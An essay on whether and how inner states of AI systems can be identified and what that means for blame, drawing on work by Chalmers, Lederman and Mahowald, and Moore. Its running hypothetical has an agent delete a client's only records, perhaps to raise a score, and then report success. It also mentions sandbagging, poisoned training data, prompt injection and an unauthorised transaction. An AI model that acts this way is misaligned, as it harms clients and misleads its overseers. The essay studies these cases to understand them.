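# Identifying the Inner States of Complex, Changing AI Systems, and What Follows for Moral Responsibility

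## What an inner state is and what it takes to identify one

In everyday speech, people say things like "the chatbot knew the answer was wrong" or "the agent wanted to finish quickly". These statements attribute mental states to AI systems, a topic in the philosophy of mind, machine learning research and, increasingly, law. The questions are what in the system, if anything, makes such a statement true, how anyone could check it, and, if the system has done harm, whether the answer changes who deserves the blame.

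Most of the current discussion is about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, and agents, which are language models joined to software that carries out the commands they write. Its vocabulary comes from human psychology. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes, because each is a stance (believing, wanting, intending) towards a proposition (such as that it is hot outside). In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) argues that people will need such attitudes to understand AI systems, much as they need them to understand one another. The stance matters as much as the proposition, since a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one whose goal is a war.

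### The deleted records

In a hypothetical case, a company gives a software agent access to its shared storage and tells it to tidy up. An automatic check scores the job by how much space the agent frees. The agent deletes many files, including the only copy of one client's records, and then reports that the clean-up succeeded.

At least three explanations fit these facts:

- Ignorance: the agent did not know it was the only copy. Perhaps another folder had a similar name and the agent treated it as a backup.
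- Indifference: the agent knew it was the only copy and gave this no weight. The folder looked old, the instruction was to tidy, and the missing backup made no difference to what the agent did.
- Score-seeking: the agent deleted the records as a means to a good score. They took up a lot of space, and the check rewarded free space.

Ignorance, indifference and score-seeking are distinct explanations because they differ in what they imply would have happened under other conditions. If the agent deleted the folder because it didn't know the backup was missing, telling it would have saved the folder, but if it was indifferent, telling it would have changed nothing. If it was seeking a score, the folder would have survived had the company switched off the check, whereas an indifferent agent would still have deleted it to keep things tidy.

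The records are gone in every version, but people would judge a human clerk differently in each. A clerk who did not know made a mistake, maybe a careless one. A clerk who knew and did not care showed contempt for the client, and one who did it for a bonus sacrificed the client on purpose. The agent's report of success is an error if the agent was ignorant, but under the other explanations it leaves out something the agent had registered. Whether a machine that may feel nothing can deserve blame is a separate dispute, but the explanations also direct attention to different people. If the agent was ignorant, attention turns to whoever gave it permission to delete without telling it how backups worked. If it was indifferent, attention turns to whoever trained it, and if it was seeking a score, to whoever designed the check.

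### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the process, the network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer many simple units take in numbers, multiply them by factors, add up the results, apply a simple function and pass the outcome on. The factors are the network's weights. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. With x for the input, θ for the weights and n layers:

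a₀ = x, and aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁; θ) for k = 1, …, n

The last list, aₙ, is the output. Most language models use the transformer design, which adds a step called attention. Attention updates the list for one token using information from the lists for other tokens. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information from "class" into the list for "it".

The network outputs a probability for each token that might come next, given all the tokens so far: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Software picks one of these tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. In an agent, some of the tokens spell out commands, such as one to list or delete a folder. The surrounding software executes the command, adds the result to the text and runs the network again.

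Training sets the weights. An algorithm adjusts them slightly after each batch of examples to improve the network's predictions. Over a very large body of text, this produces a base model that can plausibly continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the model, changing its weights through further training on example conversations and human rankings of answers.

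The training objective shapes a network but does not fully describe what the network came to do in order to meet it, and fine-tuning adds further objectives. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system built to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot know or want anything. To find out whether there is anything belief-like inside, one has to examine the trained network.

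### Where the state sits during a task

A system's inner state is whatever inside it, together with its next input, determines what it does next, or the probabilities of what it does next if the software picks tokens at random. In a working agent, this state has several parts. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of machine memory, distinguishes the weights, the context window (the text the model is currently working on) and external storage. Activations also belong on the list, although their status is unusual.

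During a task, the weights normally stay fixed while the text grows with every command and result. The activations are temporary. The network computes them from the text, uses them to produce the next token, and can always recompute them. According to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, a typical chat service recalculates the entire conversation each time the user adds a message, often on a different machine. Many systems cache intermediate results to avoid repeating this work. *Learning to Remember* (2026) classes such caches as memory for a single session, unlike changes in the weights, which last across sessions. But the cache adds no information, because it holds only what the network could recompute from the same text.

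External storage works differently again. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) writes an agent's step as a formula which, slightly simplified, is

yₜ ~ f_θ(oₜ ⊕ ψ(Mₜ; qₜ))

Here oₜ is what the agent currently observes, Mₜ is everything in its store, ψ fetches the items that match a query qₜ, and ⊕ joins them to the input. The output yₜ is a draw from the resulting probabilities. The store affects behaviour only through the items ψ fetches, and the weights θ do not change. Suppose the storage agent had saved a note a month earlier that this client's records had no backup. If no query retrieved the note, it did not influence the deletion. In that case, the agent knew there was no backup in roughly the sense in which a person knows what is written on a paper at the bottom of a drawer.

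The weights and the full text, including any notes fetched into it, determine the activations, so there is nowhere else a hidden belief could be stored. But the activations are hard to interpret because they are enormous lists of unlabeled numbers.

Missing records also make it harder to identify an inner state after the fact. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that activations, caches and the exact text assembled for the model exist only briefly, and that operators rarely save them. Investigators can recompute the activations and caches if they have the same weights and text, but not if their supplier has updated the model without telling them.

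Their example is an agent at a financial advisory firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The suspected causes are in different places. Poisoned fine-tuning data would have changed the weights, a corrupted database entry would be in the external store, and a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads) would be in the running text. A weak check on the transaction tool would be outside the model altogether. Finding the cause narrows down where to look, but identifying what the agent believed or wanted is a separate task.

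### Standing states, current states and the prefix "quasi-"

A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief and contrast it with an occurrent state, such as actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional states and the activations occurrent ones. Both kinds of state matter in the storage case. A tendency to put scores ahead of other people's data would be a disposition, present in the weights before anyone mentioned storage. Registering that this folder had no backup would be an occurrent state, present for perhaps a few steps of one run. Tests on many other tasks can provide evidence of the tendency, but much less evidence of what the agent registered at the moment of deletion.

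What a state does is also distinct from what, if anything, it feels like. Chalmers's minimal example is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. This description doesn't require the thermostat to feel anything. Similarly, a mental-like state is an inner state that plays the role of a belief, desire or intention, whether or not it feels like anything. We can therefore ask whether the storage agent was in such a state without first settling whether it is conscious.

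Chalmers has also coined the prefix "quasi-" for this purpose. A later paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, treats the systems people converse with as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes p. This definition is a stipulation that leaves open whether the system has real beliefs, so saying "it only has quasi-beliefs" misuses the term.

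Even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, as Chalmers admits. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks this makes the notion too broad, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon adds that telling a model to play a villain can immediately reverse its quasi-beliefs, which looks more like prediction from context than like psychology.

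The objection that quasi-beliefs are too easy to attribute seems misplaced, because the term is meant to postpone the question of whether a system really has beliefs. The objection does show that a quasi-belief cannot support blame by itself, since even a vacuum cleaner can have one. The objection that quasi-beliefs are unstable is harder to dismiss. If small changes in wording determine whether the storage agent acts as if it knows there is no backup, then the question of whether it knew may have an answer only for a specific wording.

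An agent can also have a quasi-belief without the corresponding mental-like state. Behaviour alone defines a quasi-belief, while a mental-like state has to be something inside the system that produces the behaviour. An agent might consistently act as if it believed a backup existed, even though no single pattern in its activations produced those actions. Theories of belief differ on whether real belief requires such a pattern.

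### What an examiner can reach

An examiner can have three levels of access to evidence about an agent's state. At the first, the examiner sees only outputs, such as the commands, the missing files, and the final message. At the second, the examiner also sees the written reasoning, often called the chain of thought, that many models produce before they act. At the third, the examiner can read and alter the model's weights and activations.

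Researchers use the usual colour names for these levels inconsistently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count written reasoning as part of "black-box" access and reserve "grey-box" for a partial view of the model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, with no view of the internals.

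Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only a model's outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving several outside organisations direct access to chains of thought, partly so they could detect deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that this access is still too little, because a model can register that it is being tested without this appearing in its written reasoning.

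In the storage case, the outputs are the same under all three explanations. A line of reasoning such as "no backup found, deleting anyway" would be strong evidence against ignorance. The absence of such a line would show little, because written reasoning often omits or misstates what produced the result.

Researchers with access to a network's internals have two basic tools. The first, a probe, is a small classifier trained to read one property from the network's activations. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers train a probe on sentences whose subject is known to be singular or plural, then test whether it can tell which is which in new sentences. Such classifiers are often scored by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

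A good score shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, in which they change an activation and observe what the network then does. If erasing the singular-plural information makes the network write "the keys is", the network was relying on that information.

### Three things "identify" can mean

Someone who claims to have identified a state in an AI system may have done any of three things, some much harder than others.

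Detection is the least demanding form of identification. It means showing that a certain kind of state is present. A probe that distinguishes folders with backups from those without would detect something in the storage agent that varies with backups. This is far from knowing what the agent took to be true.

Identifying the content of an inner state takes more than finding which concepts are active. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, which is compatible with both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Even if we know the proposition, the system might hold it as a belief, a goal or a mere supposition. Likewise, activity related to "only copy" might represent "this is the only copy", "this is not the only copy" or "check whether this is the only copy", which have very different implications for blame.

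The most demanding sense is uniqueness, which requires showing that no rival description fits the evidence as well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from the activations at some layer, we can claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the network might drive both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we can claim that intervening at that layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. But the layer could still be one of several routes to refusal, and the effect may not hold for new kinds of prompt.

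Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that we cannot tell apart using the available interactions an equivalence class. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up will not reveal the difference, but a magnet will.

A short piece of probability theory in Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, shows why more evidence of the same sort does not help. Let o be everything observed, such as the storage agent's logs, and let z be the hidden fact, here ignorance, indifference or score-seeking. Any proposed account q of how the hidden fact relates to the observations gives a joint distribution

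p_q(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

Summing over z gives p(o) whichever q one chooses. An account that attributes everything to ignorance therefore fits the logs as well as one that attributes everything to score-seeking, and collecting more logs would not change this. Choosing between them requires either a justified assumption that rules out some choices of q or a new kind of evidence. A state is identifiable when the evidence, given stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. For the storage agent, new evidence might come from running it again with the score switched off or from examining its internal computations. But internal computations may not be enough to identify a state. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that most current attempts to explain networks from these computations look for structures that the computations do not uniquely determine.

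How far the evidence must narrow the possibilities to one depends on what the answer is for. When several possibilities remain, Mukundan and colleagues ask whether the proposed action would be justified under all of them. Two researchers might disagree about which layers of the storage agent represented the missing backup, but agree that the agent represented it somewhere and deleted the folder anyway. A scientist would want to resolve that dispute, but a court could probably leave it open. The court would still need to settle whether the agent acted out of ignorance, indifference or score-seeking, because the verdict depends on the answer.

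## When an internal state counts as a belief, a desire or an intention

Whether the storage agent knew that the folder had no backup depends partly on what it takes to know something, which philosophers dispute even for people. The dispute seldom matters in practice for people, because someone who behaves like a believer also has a brain much like other believers' brains. An AI system can behave like a believer while working very differently from a brain, so theories that lead to the same conclusion about a person can lead to different conclusions about the system.

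Belief, desire and intention are only some of the attitudes a person can take to a proposition. Someone can also suppose that it is raining just to work out what would follow. Belief comes in degrees, called credences. A person with a credence of 0.25 in rain thinks there is a one in four chance of it. The counterpart for desire is utility, which ranks outcomes. An intention is directed at one's own action, such as eating lunch soon.

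Chalmers connects belief and desire through a principle about action, on which a system desires p, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring about p if its beliefs were true. He thinks some version of this principle is part of what the words "belief" and "desire" mean. But the principle leaves open whether a pattern of behaviour is enough for a system to have beliefs and desires, or whether something inside it has to correspond to each one.

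### Attitudes as the best explanation of behaviour

According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour. The view owes much to Donald Davidson, who in 1973 described the task of working out from behaviour alone what an unknown speaker believes, wants and means. Because many combinations of belief and desire fit the same behaviour, Davidson added a principle of charity, under which the interpreter should assume that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Daniel Dennett later used the term "intentional stance" for the strategy of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent.

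David Lewis instead imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the facts about his brain, and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. His principle of charity was also different, since it has the interpreter attribute to Karl the mistakes that anyone with Karl's evidence and training would make, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Nobody has ever had such complete physical information about a person, but the developers of a language model come close to having it about their model, since they can read every weight and activation.

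In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models. In their version, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and those predictions are easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is a bad explanation because there is no independent way to tell when an apple wants this. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" is much better because it also predicts that she won't want more after several cups and may well want some tomorrow. Atomic physics would predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could derive those predictions in practice.

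Suppose someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks it to describe Lu. The model writes that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The hypothesis that the model believes Lu is a French history professor predicts most of these answers, while an explanation in terms of weights and training data would be correct but nearly useless for prediction. The hypothesis still works if the model makes some details up. If it fabricates that Lu teaches at Harvard, for example, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. The hypothesis would fail only if the model's answers contradicted one another so often that attributing beliefs to it no longer predicted anything.

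Lederman and Mahowald separately argue that language models have intentions. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone only if whoever introduced it intended it to, and no human author had used this name for Robespierre. One could try to attribute the intention to the person who wrote the prompt, but the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that the model has intentions, but grant that one could instead deny that the name refers to anyone.

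An interpretationist would settle the storage case by asking which hypothesis best predicts what the agent does across many variations of the task, such as when someone tells it that the backup is missing. The contents of its activations would matter only insofar as they help predict this behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald therefore expect that progress in understanding networks will not undermine the case that language models have beliefs, just as neuroscience hasn't shown that people lack them.

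What counts as easy to derive depends on who is deriving it. If a new tool let engineers predict a model's answers directly from its weights, the belief hypothesis would lose much of its advantage even though the model had not changed. It would be odd if a system could lose its beliefs because engineers got a better tool, though Lederman and Mahowald doubt that such a tool is coming.

### Attitudes as representations with a causal role

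Representationalists avoid this problem by holding that a belief requires an internal representation that plays the right causal role. They treat behaviour only as evidence of such a representation.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules.

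- Information: the state has to carry information about what it represents. Probes could read whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.
- Causal power: the state has to affect what the system does. When the researchers altered the activations that encoded a square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.
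- Reasoning: the state has to take part in something like ordinary reasoning, a condition that comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Othello-GPT could handle boards that no legal game can reach, although later work found that it also relies on a patchwork of rules of thumb.
- Structure: relations among the states have to mirror relations in the world. GPT-3, given examples of only some compass directions on a grid, could correctly name the others, even when the experimenters rotated the grid.
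- Selection: the state has to come from a process that favoured it for what it tracks, as evolution favoured eyes. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process.

The evidence for these conditions varies in strength. The experiment on directions measured only GPT-3's answers, so it is indirect evidence about internal structure. The evidence on information and causal power is more direct, because the researchers read and changed the activations.

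Having beliefs and desires takes more than representing the world. Goldstein and Levinstein think it also requires stable dispositions to act. For language models, they think the crucial question is whether the outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. If they are right, there is better evidence that language models represent things than that they have desires.

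Representationalists also have to say which causal role makes a representation a belief or a desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, whose designers give them representations, written in ordinary sentences, that are meant to work as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology. It says the conclusion that these agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense is hard to resist. It also contrasts two forms of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do. Narrow dispositionalists define belief by dispositions to behave and think in certain ways, so on their view language agents can have beliefs. Psychofunctionalists define belief by the role scientific psychology finds it to play, and they may refuse to attribute beliefs to systems built so differently from humans, even if they agree with narrow dispositionalists on every fact about how those systems work.

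### Four criteria for a belief-like state

For people, there is an ingenious way to measure beliefs from behaviour. An experimenter asks someone to announce a credence x in a statement and pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. Someone whose real credence is p expects to receive

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

The expected payment is largest when the probability a person reports, x, equals their actual degree of belief, p, so a person who wants money does best by being honest. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this method fails for a language model, which cannot receive the money and might not want it. They also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That is less true of agents that carry out long tasks, but the method still requires knowing what the system wants.

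They therefore look inside the model for a way of marking statements as true or false that the model uses to generate text. They propose four criteria, each of which such a mark can meet to varying degrees.

**Accuracy** requires the mark to be mostly right about things the model should know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. A mark for "true in the story I am writing" could be consistent, work the same way for every subject and guide every sentence, yet still be wrong about the real world wherever the story differs from it. Accuracy is not enough on its own, because other properties, such as being "true and easy to verify online", coincide with truth on any usable test.

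**Coherence** requires the marks to respect logic and paraphrase. If "Paris is in France" gets the mark for true, "Paris is not in France" should get the mark for false. A mark could be right about simple statements on every subject, and steer the output, but still fail this criterion because it stays the same when "not" is added. A published method for reading beliefs from activations failed in a similar way. Its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it has to be either even or odd. However, a mark for "true in some imaginary world" could also be perfectly coherent.

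**Uniformity** requires a network to mark truth with the same code in every domain. Suppose a network marks truths about cities with a high value and truths about numbers with a low one. Its marks could be accurate and coherent within each domain, and the network could rely on them, but an investigator who learned the code from cities would misread the marks for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is pragmatic. Such a network would still track the truth, though people would find its code hard to read, and better tools could make a complicated code count as uniform. So their standard, like interpretationism, depends partly on the interpreter's abilities.

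**Use** requires the model to rely on the mark as one relies on a belief. A mark could be accurate, coherent and uniform but have no effect on any later computation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine testing for use by pushing a model's mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and then asking it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was relying on the mark. In general such tests are harder to design, because what a belief leads to depends on the system's aims, and true beliefs can help a model deceive as well as tell the truth.

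The criteria cover only belief. Extending them to desire would be difficult because desires are not true or false, so a probe for them could not be trained or scored on that basis. It would therefore be easier to test whether the storage agent was ignorant than to tell whether it was indifferent or score-seeking.

### Keeping a log of a system's attitudes

Chalmers has a more ambitious aim. He wants to explain AI systems through their attitudes, including goals, to whole propositions, and he calls this propositional interpretability. The central challenge he sets is to build a "thought logger", a second system that would receive the details of an AI's computation and list the AI's attitudes as they change. In his small example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move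 itself.

In the storage case, a log entry such as "judgement: no other copy exists" just before the deletion would rule out ignorance. To separate indifference from score-seeking, the log would also need to record whether the goal of a higher score led to the deletion. Chalmers calls this extension "reason logging". No log could be complete, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He therefore suggests recording only the active or most significant attitudes.

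He discusses four existing methods that go part of the way:

- Causal tracing looks for the place where a network stores a fact. Researchers disrupt the network's processing of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and see which activations they must restore to get "Paris" back. They can then edit that part of the network so that it answers "Rome", and the edited model will even advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But if asked what tower Rome has, it doesn't name the Eiffel Tower, so the edit seems not to have changed a belief in the full sense.
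- Probes can test for a chosen proposition. Feng and colleagues went further by detecting names and countries separately and then working out which ones the network had tied together, which yields whole propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy.
- Sparse autoencoders are small networks that redescribe activations as a few active features out of a very large set. Nobody has to choose the features beforehand. However, they mostly correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than to propositions.
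- Written reasoning already consists of sentences and sometimes states goals, but it is not always faithful.

The activation oracle, a newer method that Goldstein and Levinstein mention, is closer in form to a thought logger. It is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

According to Chalmers, one obstacle is that methods for reading activations mostly find states that resemble beliefs, and don't reliably distinguish them from goals or suppositions. Some systems may also have no stable attitude to record, as when a model's answer changes with the wording of the question.

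A deeper obstacle is the lack of a complete theory of what gives an inner state its content. On information-based theories, a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are around. On use-based theories, it represents cats if it leads the system to talk about cats or look for them. Information-based theories work well for perception but poorly for abstract ideas such as democracy, while use-based theories often leave several contents possible. Until there is an agreed theory, two loggers could disagree about an entry and have no settled way to determine which was right.

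Content may also depend on things outside the system. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. People there have beliefs about that liquid rather than water, even if they are internally identical to people on Earth. If the same holds for AI systems, a logger would need information about the system's surroundings as well as its computations. Chalmers thinks descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" could often be enough.

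### The argument that language models have no intentions

If language models cannot have intentions, there would be nothing to record in a log of their intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that they cannot, as part of its argument that their outputs have no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise is that words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions. Suppose Sita says "a bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that she said something false. Her intention therefore determines what she said, even though another reading would be more natural. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language, since any string of sounds or marks could belong to countless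 possible languages, and something has to determine which one the speaker is using. The intention can be implicit, so the speaker need not be able to put it into words. It is enough that an internal representation explains the behaviour, as Sita's thought about the animal explains her sentence.

The second premise is that language models lack even implicit intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons:

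- A model's tokens often don't match units of meaning, and the encoding of "bat" is the same for the animal and the sports equipment.
- Training teaches the model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.
- When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the subway and wants to pass them on. A model has no such memories. It calculates how tokens relate to one another and selects the next one partly at random.

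The two premises imply that the outputs of language models are meaningless. Readers supply the meaning, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence.

The first premise is contested, but the second looks weaker. The word "bat" starts with the same encoding in both senses, but attention lets later layers use context to distinguish them. The argument from training is an instance of the redescription fallacy. In reply to a similar objection, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world may be a good way to predict text about it. They also cite Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that the activations of Llama-2 models encode where places are and when events happened. That finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model stores only relations between tokens.

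Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition of an implicit intention is more useful than their conclusion. It requires an internal representation that explains what the system does. This is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, and researchers can test for it. If their argument succeeds, the agent's report of success in the storage case would not be a lie, because it would have no meaning. But the records would still be gone, and whether the agent intended to delete them doesn't depend on what any sentence means.

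In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the opposite extreme, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from what they regard as a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They argue that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals, so ChatGPT has intentions and goals.

Critics usually object that a mind requires some feature that language models lack. Cappelen and Dever sometimes reply that the feature isn't necessary. For example, if using language required guessing what another human is attending to, dolphins could not communicate with one another. At other times they reply that models have the feature in an unfamiliar form. They argue that training on text by people who were mostly trying to tell the truth can give a model the aim of telling the truth, even though it has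 no evolutionary history to give it aims and its designers don't control what training produces.

Their most distinctive reply is that if meaningful answers require intentions, and a model gives meaningful answers, then the model has intentions. Suppose detectives have a signed confession from Smith, and someone objects that the murderer must have owned a gun and that Smith probably didn't. If the only evidence that Smith didn't own a gun is that most people in the area don't, the detectives should conclude that Smith did. Lederman and Mahowald's argument about Marion Starlight works the same way.

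Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether there is better support for the claim that the model really answers questions or for the claim that it lacks intentions. Cappelen and Dever think anyone can see that it answers. But a sceptic will say that people see only text that would be an answer if a person had written it. Looking inside the model would not settle the matter for both sides, because Cappelen and Dever hold that whether it answers questions or has intentions doesn't depend on its inner workings.

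### Systems on which the accounts disagree

A thermostat is so simple that nobody disputes how it works. It fails Lederman and Mahowald's test because the mechanical explanation is as easy to use as one about wanting warmth and also predicts what happens when a switch sticks. It does meet several of the conditions on representation, because its sensor carries information about the temperature, tracks changes in it and turns on the heating. But it fails Fodor's condition and the criterion of coherence, because it has nothing like reasoning and cannot combine "it is 60 degrees" with any other proposition. Chalmers is willing to say that it has attitudes in a generalised sense that doesn't require a mind.

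It is harder to tell what a model believes when it is playing a character. Suppose a user asks a model to speak as a doctor from 1700 who recommends bloodletting for fevers. An interpretationist can ask whether the model believes in bloodletting or is only acting. The model would say the same things during the performance either way, but not if the user stopped and asked for help with a real fever. If the model then recommends modern treatment, acting is the better explanation. However, some developers give an agent a character for its entire deployment. If the agent never leaves the role, there may be no behaviour that distinguishes the actor's beliefs from the character's.

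A representationalist could check whether the model still marks "bloodletting cures fevers" as false while it writes the doctor's lines. If it does, it is pretending. If the mark changes to true, either the model's belief has changed or the mark only ever meant "true in the current scene". Testing the mark in many other scenes could help decide between these. Whatever the result, an interpretationist could still hold that the behaviour of a permanent character is sufficient for belief.

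The sharpest disagreement concerns the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds conversations by looking up each reply in a table that contains a sensible reply to every possible conversation. Nobody could build this machine, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible strings of just 100 tokens.

Lederman and Mahowald treat the early chatbot ELIZA as a lookup table and deny that it has beliefs, because knowing that it is a table helps to predict its mistakes. The giant table makes no such mistakes. Knowing that it is a table doesn't help us predict what it will say next, since nobody could search that many entries, but we can easily predict its replies by supposing that it believes Lu teaches French history. By their three tests, it seems to have beliefs. A representationalist would say that it has none, because nothing in the table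 stands for Lu across different conversations, and changing one entry changes only one reply.

Both sides know everything about the table, so no further experiment could settle the dispute. Chalmers thinks such disputes are at least partly verbal, because several notions are close to what people call "belief" and a system can satisfy one without satisfying another. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a more radical possibility, that AI systems may be so unlike existing minds that there is no fact about how our concepts apply to them. In that case, it might be better to design new concepts. An investigator who concludes that the storage agent "knew" there was no backup would therefore have to say whether this means how the agent would behave or what it represented when it deleted the folder.

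## What behaviour alone can reveal

Interpretationists think behaviour determines what a system believes, and representationalists treat it as evidence, so both need to know how much behaviour can reveal. The question is older than modern AI. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine only by giving it inputs and recording its outputs.

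### Moore's four-state machine

Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output and, together with the next input, determines which state follows. In his example, the experimenter has the full table of how the machine works but doesn't know its starting state.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
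| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the machine outputs 1 at the start, it is in state 4. If it outputs 0, it could be in state 1, 2 or 3, and the experimenter can tell any two of these apart. Input 0 separates state 1 from state 2, because state 1 leads to state 4, which outputs 1, while state 2 leads to state 1, which outputs 0. Input 1 separates state 1 from state 3, and either input separates state 2 from state 3.

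But the experimenter has to choose a first input, and either choice destroys information. Input 0 takes both state 1 and state 3 to state 4. From then on, the machine will respond identically whichever of the two it started in, so no later input can reveal which it was. Input 1 does the same to states 1 and 2, taking both to state 3. So no single experiment on one machine will always reveal its starting state, even though the experimenter knows exactly how the machine works.

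The experimenter does learn the machine's current state. If the first output is 0 and the next input is 0, a second output of 1 means that the machine has reached state 4, and a second output of 0 means that it has reached state 1. But the experimenter can no longer determine which state the machine started in, and people investigating a harm usually need to know what state the system was in when it acted.

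### Starting again from the same state

The difficulty disappears if the experimenter can reset the machine to its unknown starting state, or has several copies in that state. The experimenter can then begin one run with input 0 and another with input 1. A machine that started in state 1 outputs 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. One that started in state 2 outputs 0 both times, and one that started in state 3 outputs 1 both times.

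A language model is unusually easy to reset, because anyone with its weights and the text so far can restore the state it was in before any given token. If the software picks tokens at random, the examiner has to run the model many times and compare how often different outputs occur.

AI agents are harder to reset because they store data outside the model and their actions change files, send messages and spend money. To rerun an agent, an investigator needs a snapshot of the stored data and a simulated copy of the agent's environment. If nobody saved these, or if the supplier has since replaced the model, the investigator has only the original run to study, as with a person.

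With a snapshot from just before the deletion, the company in the storage case could try to tell the three explanations apart by running the agent once with a note saying that no backup exists and once with the score switched off. If the agent deleted the folder both times, that could show that knowing there was no backup would have made no difference, but not that the agent originally knew, because an agent that didn't know and wouldn't have cared would do the same.

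### Variables that never reach the output

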